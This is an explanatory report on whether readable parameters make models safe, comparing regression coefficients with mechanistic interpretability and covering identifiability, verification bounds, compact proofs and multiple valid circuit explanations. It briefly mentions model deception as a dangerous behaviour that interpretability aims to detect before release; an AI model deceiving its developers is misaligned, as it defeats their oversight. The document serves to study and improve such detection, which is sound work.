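# Do readable parameters make a model safe? Failures of coefficient interpretation and their counterparts in mechanistic interpretability

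## The argument from readable parameters to safety

A parametric model is a formula with a fixed form and a limited set of numbers, called parameters, that an analyst estimates from data. Linear and logistic regression are the best-known kinds. Lenders use them to score credit, and doctors use hundreds of simple scoring systems from the same family. Such a model often has few enough parameters for a person to read them all, which many researchers and some regulators treat as a reason to trust it. Neural networks, the models behind current AI systems, can have billions of parameters with no obvious meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do, partly in the hope of earning the same kind of trust. In both cases, the argument is that people who can read a model's parts can tell what it will do, find its faults and prevent harm.

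### A risk score with three variables

Suppose a lender wants to estimate the chance that an applicant will default on a loan. The lender fits a logistic regression to its past loans, using the number of late payments in the last two years, the debt ratio (debt as a share of the credit limit) and the average age of the applicant's accounts in years. With invented numbers, the result might be:

score = −3.0 + 0.8 × late payments + 2.0 × debt ratio − 0.1 × account age

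The score is the logarithm of the odds of default, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts it to a probability. An applicant with two late payments, a debt ratio of 0.5 and accounts six years old scores −3.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 − 0.6 = −1.0, which corresponds to a 27% probability of default.

A coefficient is a parameter that multiplies one input variable. The coefficient of late payments here is 0.8, so one more late payment adds 0.8 to the score and multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2. That raises this applicant's probability of default from 27% to 45%. Another applicant, with no late payments and a debt ratio of 0.3, starts at 5%, and one late payment raises that to only 10%. The increases differ because the coefficient adds a constant amount to the log-odds, not to the probability. Even this small model therefore requires some arithmetic before someone can use its coefficients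 to make a decision.

The lender's formula has parameter-level transparency, meaning that people can inspect every parameter and each one belongs to a named variable or part. This makes the formula easy to audit. In an audit, someone independent of the model's builders examines it for faults and has the standing to get them corrected.

A safety guarantee is a stronger claim, proved under stated assumptions, that a specified harm will not occur over a specified range of inputs. Suppose the harm is refusing people with clean records, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. For an applicant with no late payments and a debt ratio of at most 0.4, the score cannot exceed −3.0 + 0.8 = −2.2, which corresponds to a predicted risk just under 10%. This arithmetic proves that the lender will never refuse such an applicant.

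### Three readings of one coefficient

People read the 0.8 in three ways. On the formula reading, it means that the score rises by 0.8 when late payments increase by one and the other two inputs stay fixed. This is true by construction. On the association reading, it means that among past borrowers with the same debt ratio and account age, those with one more late payment had about 2.2 times the odds of default. This is an estimate, and it can be wrong if the sample is small or the formula has the wrong shape. On the causal reading, it means that preventing a late payment would make the borrower less likely to default.

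A coefficient can correctly describe how an input changes a model's prediction even when that input does not cause the outcome. For example, a borrower can lower the debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending exactly as before. The predicted risk falls, as the formula implies, but the borrower is no better able to repay. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives this example in discussing FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which fits its credit models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

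### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is also a formula with numbers fitted to data. A weight is one of those numbers. It scales the signal that one unit passes to another, and it stays fixed once training ends. An activation is the number a unit produces for a particular input, so it changes with the input. Anyone with the network's file can inspect every weight, but the weights have no names, so the network has only half of parameter-level transparency.

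Researchers first tried to label individual neurons, the units of a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many neurons respond to several kinds of thing at once, as do many attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. Researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, a pattern across many neurons, that researchers take to represent one concept. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reports in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, including one for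 "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". He thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. In Amodei's example, a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". A component is any part that someone makes a claim about, whether a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a feature or a circuit.

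Some researchers start with a concept instead, such as "this statement is false", and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the network's activations. Probes are one of the main tools for inspecting networks, and they are usually logistic regressions, like the lender's score. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables.

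Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablation or activation patching. In ablation, they remove a component's activity and measure how the output changes. If the circuit above is right, removing the activity that represents "Texas" should stop the model from answering "Austin". In activation patching, they replace the activity with activity from another input, such as a question about a city in California, and check whether the answer changes to "Sacramento". Faithfulness measures how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the full network's output.

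A weight is part of the network itself, whereas a feature or circuit is an estimate about the network, much as a coefficient, read as an association or a causal effect, is an estimate about the world. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Researchers still have to do all of this even when they have every weight. They have a large advantage over the lender, though, because they can run the same network on the same input repeatedly with one component changed, while the lender cannot observe how the same borrower would have fared with one fewer late payment.

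### Who holds the belief

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models instead of opaque ones that need a second model to explain them. An interpretable model, she wrote, provides explanations that are "faithful to what the model actually computes". A separate explanation cannot match this, because one that always agreed with the opaque model would make that model unnecessary, and one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases.

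Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Many judges may not know this, but they would see it in an open formula. As an alternative, she offers a points table with five terms for age and prior arrests. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 1 means 50%. Each point adds exactly one to the log-odds, so the table has the same form as the lender's formula, with whole-number coefficients.

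Nearly all of this concerns the formula reading, and there the argument is sound. Rudin separates explaining a model from explaining the world, and she acknowledges that confounding is common in medical data. But she goes further when she discusses a network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which reflected the equipment used and not the patient's illness. With an interpretable model, she writes, the problem "would never have gone unnoticed". This is a prediction about what people will notice, so it needs evidence from actual audits. She has some from her own work on electrical failures in New York City. Competing algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but reading the models led her team to errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. This is one team's experience, without a comparison group, but it describes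 a real way that readable models can help people make fewer mistakes.

Surveys of the field often state the belief with fewer qualifications. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls a linear model transparent because users can reason about its error surface, the map of how its error varies with its parameters, and can therefore understand how it will act "in every situation it may face". But the error surface is relevant to how the model is trained, and reasoning about it does not establish how the model will act in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, still treats linear models as open to piece-by-piece analysis because the size and sign of each weight "directly indicate contribution".

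Regulators have adopted parts of this argument. The EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, which the European Commission interprets in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission excludes certain systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing. Its stated reasons are that such systems are simple and familiar, and it counts many years of settled use in favour of excluding them, but it does not argue that anyone can read the coefficients. It is also unclear whether a lender's score would be excluded, because the Commission describes basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, and a regression fitted to past loans learns from them. The Irish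 Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (February 2025) that logistic regression falls within the Act's definition.

Bank supervisors tie risk to complexity more directly. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. It calls for "effective challenge", critical analysis by independent experts with the influence to change the model, which is close to what this report calls an audit. It also warns that a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new.

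British supervisors address readability more directly. In its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects higher risk from models that are hard to explain in non-technical terms or whose output is hard to predict from the input. At its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), it told banks that opaque models bring more uncertainty than "traditional" ones and that simpler techniques may sometimes be more reliable. None of these supervisors treats a model as safe just because it is readable, and all of them still want testing and monitoring. They treat readability as lowering risk but do not state by how much.

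Amodei has the same hope for neural networks. He argues that because developers cannot see how a model works inside, they cannot predict dangerous behaviour such as deception and so struggle to rule it out. He wants a "brain scan" that would find a wide range of faults before release, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also expects better interpretability to help bound the range of errors a network could make, which is close to the language of guarantees. But he concedes that a full catalogue of concepts and circuits would not by itself reduce any risk, and that someone must still show how to use it.

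### Early doubts about linear models

Lipton questioned the belief before most of these documents were written. He distinguished three properties that people conflate when they call a model "interpretable". A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it reaches a single solution. Linear models are algorithmically transparent, but they aren't simulatable when they have thousands of inputs. They also aren't decomposable when analysts heavily process the inputs, which linear models often need to perform as well as networks. In such cases, a compact network could be more transparent than a linear model.

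Lipton noted that coefficients are fragile even when the inputs are plain. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, yet each version of the model is equally readable. He acknowledged that linear models have the better record in the study of the natural world, but he knew of no theoretical reason why they must.

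Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, add the objection that a coefficient depends on the unit of measurement. They imagine a cancer test that adds 0.3 times a tumour's size in square millimetres to 0.5 times its percentage growth. Growth seems to matter more. If size is measured in square centimetres instead, its coefficient becomes 30 and size seems to matter far more, although the predictions are the same. The example shows that coefficients can't be compared without accounting for their units, but it doesn't undermine reading a single coefficient together with its unit.

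Correlated inputs are a harder problem. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) repeat the standard claim that a coefficient's size and sign show its variable's influence, but add that coefficients do not give adequate information about each input's contribution when inputs are correlated. The Prudential Regulation Authority made the same complaint about the tools banks use to explain opaque models, so correlation among inputs is no reason to prefer coefficients to those tools.

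### The seven conditions

For both the lender's score and a network, the argument from "anyone can read the parameters" to "the model is safe" depends on seven claims that its defenders seldom write out.

1. The parameters are unique. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a claim is about the estimand, as distinct from the number used to estimate it, and they speak of identifiability when the evidence and assumptions admit only one value of it. If late payments and debt ratios rise and fall together, a formula that leans on one may fit as well as a formula that leans on the other. Two different circuits might likewise account for the same behaviour.

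2. The parameters refer to what their names suggest. A column headed "late payments" may hold payments that the bank posted late. The name of a network feature is a label that a researcher, or another AI model, wrote after looking at the inputs that activate it.

3. The parameters reflect causes. Confounding is an association between two things that a common cause produces, wholly or partly. Losing a job can lead both to late payments and to default, and paying one bill on time would not bring the job back.

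4. It is clear which kind of effect they measure. Late payments may raise the debt ratio through penalty charges. The direct effect of a late payment holds such intermediate steps fixed, while the total effect includes every route. A regression with the debt ratio in it aims at the direct effect, and a reader may want the total. Ablating a component raises the same question, since later components respond to its absence.

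5. The parameters hold for individual cases and not only on average. A coefficient of 0.8 could combine people in financial trouble with people who merely forget to pay. An average over thousands of prompts can hide the same kind of mixture.

6. The parameters persist when conditions change. Recessions arrive, lenders move into new markets, and borrowers learn how the score works. Developers retrain networks, and users give them inputs that no researcher tried.

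7. An auditor will notice what is wrong. A fault in plain view protects nobody until a person recognises it as a fault, and Rudin's remark about the x-rays takes for granted that someone would.

Different claims depend on different conditions. The proof that the lender will never refuse certain applicants follows from arithmetic and requires none of the first six conditions. A forecast of how many new borrowers will default requires the coefficients to persist. Advice to one borrower on how to become a better risk requires the coefficients to reflect causes, measure a known kind of effect and hold for that particular borrower.

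## What known parameters prove about a model's outputs

The proof that the lender will never refuse certain applicants is one case of a general result about linear models. Take any score of the form

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are inputs, the w's are coefficients and b is a constant. Suppose each input xᵢ may move up or down by at most rᵢ. If the inputs move by d₁, d₂ and so on, the score changes by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ, because everything else cancels. No term in that sum can exceed |wᵢ|rᵢ in size, so the score cannot change by more than

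|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … + |wₙ|rₙ

This limit is exact because the score reaches it when every input changes by its full allowance, rising where the coefficient is positive and falling where it is negative.

With coefficients of 2, −1 and 0.5 and allowances of 1, 2 and 4, the largest possible change in the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The third input has the smallest coefficient but contributes as much as the others because it can move furthest. If an applicant's score is more than 6 below the point at which the lender refuses, no permitted change to the inputs can lead to a refusal. We can know this without running the model on test cases. The calculation takes one multiplication per input, so it stays easy with a million inputs.

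The lender could use the bound to check whether clerical errors could change a decision. Suppose its records may be wrong by up to one late payment, 0.1 in the debt ratio and one year in account age. With coefficients of 0.8, 2.0 and −0.1, such errors can shift the score by at most 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1. An applicant with no recorded late payments, a debt ratio of 0.1 and accounts ten years old scores −3.8. Correcting the record could raise the score to at most −2.7, which corresponds to a predicted risk of about 6%. The lender refuses only applicants whose predicted risk is above 10%, so it would accept this one either way. A defendant scored by COMPAS can't make the same check, because the formula is secret.

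The signs of the coefficients also prove monotonicity, which means that raising an input can only move the output in the direction of its coefficient's sign. Since the coefficient of late payments is positive, no applicant can lower the predicted risk by paying late. The coefficients give the exact size of a change too, so cutting the debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers every applicant's score by 0.4. These results require each input to appear in the formula once and on its own. If the formula also contained the square of the debt ratio, the sign of one coefficient would no longer determine the direction of the effect.

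### What the arithmetic does not cover

The calculation about clerical errors assumes that the size of the errors is known. If a bank merges two customers' files, the count of late payments could be wrong by ten, and inspecting the coefficients would not uncover the mistake. Someone has to compare the records with the original documents to find it.

The bound also doesn't depend on whether the score predicts default. An analyst could replace the three coefficients with random numbers and still prove the same kind of limit, although the score would be useless. The proof covers only the score, not how the bank uses it. A loan officer might override it, or the bank might start using it to set interest rates, and a theorem about refusals would not protect anyone from a ruinous rate. To get a safety guarantee, someone must first express the harm as a condition on the model's output. This is easy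 for refusing an applicant with a clean record, but treating applicants unfairly needs a definition that people may dispute.

### Why a network's weights give no comparable bound

The owner of a neural network has all its weights too, but the nonlinear units between the layers make it harder to work out from them how the output behaves. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network has one input x and two such units, one computing max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x). The network adds them, so its output is the distance of x from zero. All four weights are known, and each is 1 or −1. But the network isn't monotonic, because raising x from −1 to 0 lowers the output and raising it from 0 to 1 increases it.

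Bounding the output is harder as well. If x lies between −1 and 1, each unit can reach 1, and adding the two maxima gives a limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never active together. The limit of 2 is valid but loose, and such limits tend to get looser when the step is repeated through many layers. A network's weights always yield some bound, but for a large network it is usually too loose to be useful. Developers can instead train a network to respect a global limit on how fast its output can change with its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this reduces accuracy and still gives guarantees too weak to justify the loss.

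An exact answer requires splitting the problem into cases. The tiny network follows one linear formula when x is positive and another when x is negative, so the linear bound works within each case. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. It also proves that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

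Even so, they proved real safety properties. Their 45 networks were prototypes for a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their algorithm delays splitting the problem into cases until it has to, and many units turned out not to affect the property being checked. They proved, for example, that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close enough and on a collision course. This is a safety guarantee in this report's sense, though it covers only the advice, not the sensors or the aircraft's response. The proof did not require knowing what any weight meant. Likewise, the linear bound would still hold if the inputs in the lender's formula had no names. The guarantee comes from a structure simple enough to search, and readable names are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

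Verification has progressed since then, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual contest for verification software, still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem. One set of tasks is to determine whether small changes to the pixels can alter the answer of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tasks for transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much smaller. The contest's two image transformers have two and three layers, classify only about 60% of images correctly, and are tested against changes of at most one brightness step in 255. Monotonicity can be read from a coefficient's sign, but for the contest's networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, a program must verify it separately around each chosen input.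 Ladner and colleagues also point out that verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic whereas computers round, so a result very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

Language models also have too many possible inputs to check one by one. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive about 10^2,406 different texts of 512 tokens. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* explains, a verifier that treats the model as a black box must in the worst case check every one. The alternative is to use knowledge of the model's internal workings.

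### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task simple enough to check completely. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differed only in their random starting point. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the approximately 16.8 million possible inputs.

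The researchers then worked out how the models did it. The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and the head copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers turned this explanation into a proof. A program calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the bound holds for any model of this type. The program assumes the worst case for any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover.

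Using more of the explanation shortens the proof but can weaken its guarantee. Running the model on every input takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof relies on the fact that the head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. To cover the input 5, 9, 2, 7, the proof only has to check inputs made up of 9, 7 and at most one of the other two numbers. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95.3% accuracy. Using the rest of the explanation, including the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, reduces the proof to about 2 million operations but lowers the guarantee to 70%. Some of the 102 proof strategies tested guaranteed practically nothing. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was closer to the true accuracy in models that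 matched the explanation more closely.

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. A simplified description of each weight matrix leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. In the real model these remainders mostly don't reinforce one another, but a proof has to assume that they might. When the researchers simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound worthless. The same problem arose in the two-unit network, where adding separate maxima gave 2 instead of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up. If they are right, better interpretability alone will not remove the obstacle.

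The result is also a bound on average accuracy, which is weaker than a safety guarantee. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on almost 790,000 inputs, although the models actually fail on about 13,000. The method can handle other performance measures, but only if someone can specify them formally.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Later work has used the method mainly to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof. Researchers have since applied the method to networks that perform group operations, a form of abstract arithmetic, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length.

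*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which describes that result, gives a recipe that could in principle convert any crosscoder into a proof, removing the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe activity in many layers at once. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the recipe produced useful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises where several features affect the same neuron. Penalising this overlap in training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%.

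Another approach is to estimate a network's typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case bounds. Gross and colleagues suggested this, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, has pursued it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of simple networks without running them on sample inputs, and with less computation than sampling requires. However, the networks are untrained, and the estimates lack the guarantee that a proof provides.

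Verification software can also check whether an explanation matches the model. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) joined a small image network and a proposed circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier proved that the circuit's outputs stayed close to the original network's for every input in a region around chosen images. Circuits found by the usual method of testing samples stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

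Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this kind of proof to GPT-2, an early language model, to limit how far a sparse autoencoder's version of a layer could drift from the real one when words were replaced with synonyms. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. This was partly because GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word. Their verifier can't yet handle the whole model, so they treated each layer separately and built its range of inputs from sampled sentences. A limit proved this way covers only one layer's explanation over that range, and a perfectly explained model could still be dangerous.

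### Making the weights readable

Other researchers have tried to make the weights themselves meaningful, which is the half of parameter-level transparency that networks lack. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

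Reading these circuits let the researchers predict a failure. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did, both in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that readable weights can help people find faults, but it does not guarantee that no others remain. The researchers tested the circuits by ablation and did not prove any safety property, although a circuit with nine connections looks like a promising subject for a compact proof. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable systems.

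Even in sparse models, most of the remaining weights are hard to describe simply. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed weights one at a time and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in another sparse model. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, which is less than a lender knows about a coefficient.

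Parameter decomposition looks for meaningful pieces within the weights of an ordinary network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices. They trained these pieces so that the network needs as few as possible for any one input, and randomly weakening the rest leaves the output unchanged. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

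In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor method to a real but small language model with 67 million parameters. They divided it into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 had any effect and about 205 were in use at each position in a text. They used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. But when they removed the supposedly unneeded pieces, the model performed only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on how they removed them.

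The researchers also searched for the most damaging combinations of unneeded pieces to remove. This test is much closer to what a proof would require. After 20 steps of searching, the output still resembled the original to some degree. After 160 steps, the difference was about 30 times as large, and they call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust". They add that complete robustness may not be desirable. Still, a proof that ignored the unneeded pieces would fail on this model. Neither of the two decomposition studies proved a safety property.

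*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. It ties each piece of a weight matrix to the features that piece reads or writes, partly because the weights alone can be decomposed in more than one way.

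## Whether the parameters are the only ones that fit

Analysts can sometimes fit the same data with more than one set of coefficients, just as researchers can break a network's weights into pieces in more than one way. A model is not identifiable when at least two sets of parameter values would produce the same distribution of data. Those sets fit equally well no matter how much data of the same kind an analyst collects.

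Suppose a lender buys counts of late payments from two credit bureaus, and the two counts, x₁ and x₂, have been equal for every past borrower. The lender predicts a measure of risk with the formula b₁x₁ + b₂x₂.

| Coefficients (b₁, b₂) | Both bureaus report 1 | Both bureaus report 3 | First reports 1, second reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| (10, −8) | 2 | 6 | 10 |

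Every pair of coefficients that adds up to 2 gives the same predictions for past borrowers, so the data determine the sum but not the split. The formulas give different predictions when one bureau misses a late payment that the other records. An analyst who happened to get (10, −8) might also tell the lender that late payments reported by the second bureau are a good sign.

The lender can still bound how far errors in the counts would move the prediction of whichever formula it adopts. If each count may be wrong by one, the prediction can move by at most 1 + 1 = 2 with the first pair and 10 + 8 = 18 with the third. That is a good reason to prefer the first pair, though it doesn't come from the data. Ridge regression, a common remedy, also favours the first pair because it penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 2 for (1, 1), 4 for (2, 0) and 164 for (10, −8). The penalty makes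 the answer unique, but only by convention, and it would favour (1, 1) even if the second bureau's count had no bearing on risk.

### Inputs that nearly coincide

Real inputs rarely match exactly. When two inputs have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. That is about 5 times at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99, where the lender would need about 50 times as many borrowers to reach the same precision. The sum of the coefficients is still easy to estimate. At a correlation of 0.99, if both inputs vary equally, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 14 times as large for the difference between the coefficients as for their sum. The estimates are still right on average, but readers have to check the standard errors to see how imprecise each coefficient is.

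Models can also fit equally well while using different inputs. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he considered choosing the best five of 30 inputs for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and several may produce models with almost the same error that suggest different inputs matter.

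### How much analysts' choices matter

In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) compared applied economists to farmers who notice that crops grow better under trees. One farmer credits bird droppings and another credits shade, and the data can't show which farmer is right because the two always occur together.

Leamer's main example is the death penalty. In data on 44 American states in 1950, a regression of the murder rate on punishment, economic and social variables implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. He then imagined five researchers who disagree about which variables belong in the formula. He calculated the lowest and highest estimates each researcher could get by dropping or combining the variables they considered doubtful.

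| Researcher | Variables the researcher insists on | Change in murders per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 to −0.86 |
| Rational maximiser | Punishment and economic | −15.91 to −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 to 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 to 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 to 4.10 |

The first two researchers could say that the deterrent effect holds under every choice they take seriously, while the other three could find that executions increase murder. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was "too fragile to be believed". He also pointed out that a larger sample reduces random error but not the uncertainty about omitted variables.

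His method has critics. McAleer and Veall (1989), in *How Fragile Are Fragile Inferences?*, calculated standard errors for the extreme estimates and found some large enough to call for caution. Ehrlich and Liu (1999), in *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, applied the method to well-known economic models, such as those of demand and production, and argued that it is inherently flawed. The method is also a harsh test, because an odd combination of variables may produce an extreme estimate that no sensible analyst would report.

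A fairer test is to examine the whole range of estimates. Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015), in *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification*, did this for 417 possible influences on mortality in an American health survey. They chose 13 variables an analyst might adjust for. Including or omitting each one gives 2¹³ = 8,192 regressions for every influence. For 31% of the influences, the estimates near the top and bottom of the range had opposite signs. In a talk summarised in *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*, Ioannidis gave the example of vitamin E, which appears to raise or lower the risk of death depending on the adjustments.

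Real analysts also reach different estimates from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for these players (a ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), Huntington-Klein and colleagues asked 146 teams to estimate how an American immigration programme affected employment. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the organisers prescribed the research design and supplied cleaned data, the span fell only to 2.4.

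Not all of this variation shows a lack of identifiability. Analysts who adjust for different variables are estimating different quantities, and some adjustments are mistakes. *Periodontitis and Systemic Disease* found that the choice of adjustments could change the size and direction of the link between gum disease and other illnesses, but it acknowledges that its method treats every choice as equally plausible. Causal knowledge could rule some of them out. But a published coefficient doesn't show how many others the same data would have allowed.

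### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

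One search began with circuits. The researchers ran each subset of neurons and connections as if it were a complete network and kept the 85 that got every answer right. In each circuit, they looked layer by layer for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched each neuron's activity. A neuron often matched several gates, because its activity could be divided into "true" and "false" in several consistent ways. They counted each valid combination of gates as one interpretation and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

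The other search began with two algorithms for calculating XOR. One way to calculate XOR is "A or B, and not both". The researchers looked for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match with a form of activation patching, making equivalent swaps in the network and the algorithm and checking that both gave the same output. After redundant versions were removed, 159 matches passed every test. These included matches for both algorithms, so the tests couldn't determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

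Some of these explanations differ less than one would expect from the totals. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe, the successful algorithms included "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". These are logically equivalent and matched the same neurons, with "true" and "false" swapped. Other matches placed the same step in different neurons, so they do conflict about how the network works.

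The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. The true numbers of interpretations are higher because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had multiple explanations.

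Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates they were trained to compute rose from one to four, and then levelled off, probably because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform a huge number of tasks, but they are also vastly larger, and nobody can list all their circuits to find out which effect is stronger. In a network somewhat larger than those trained on gates, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

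### How circuits change with the data

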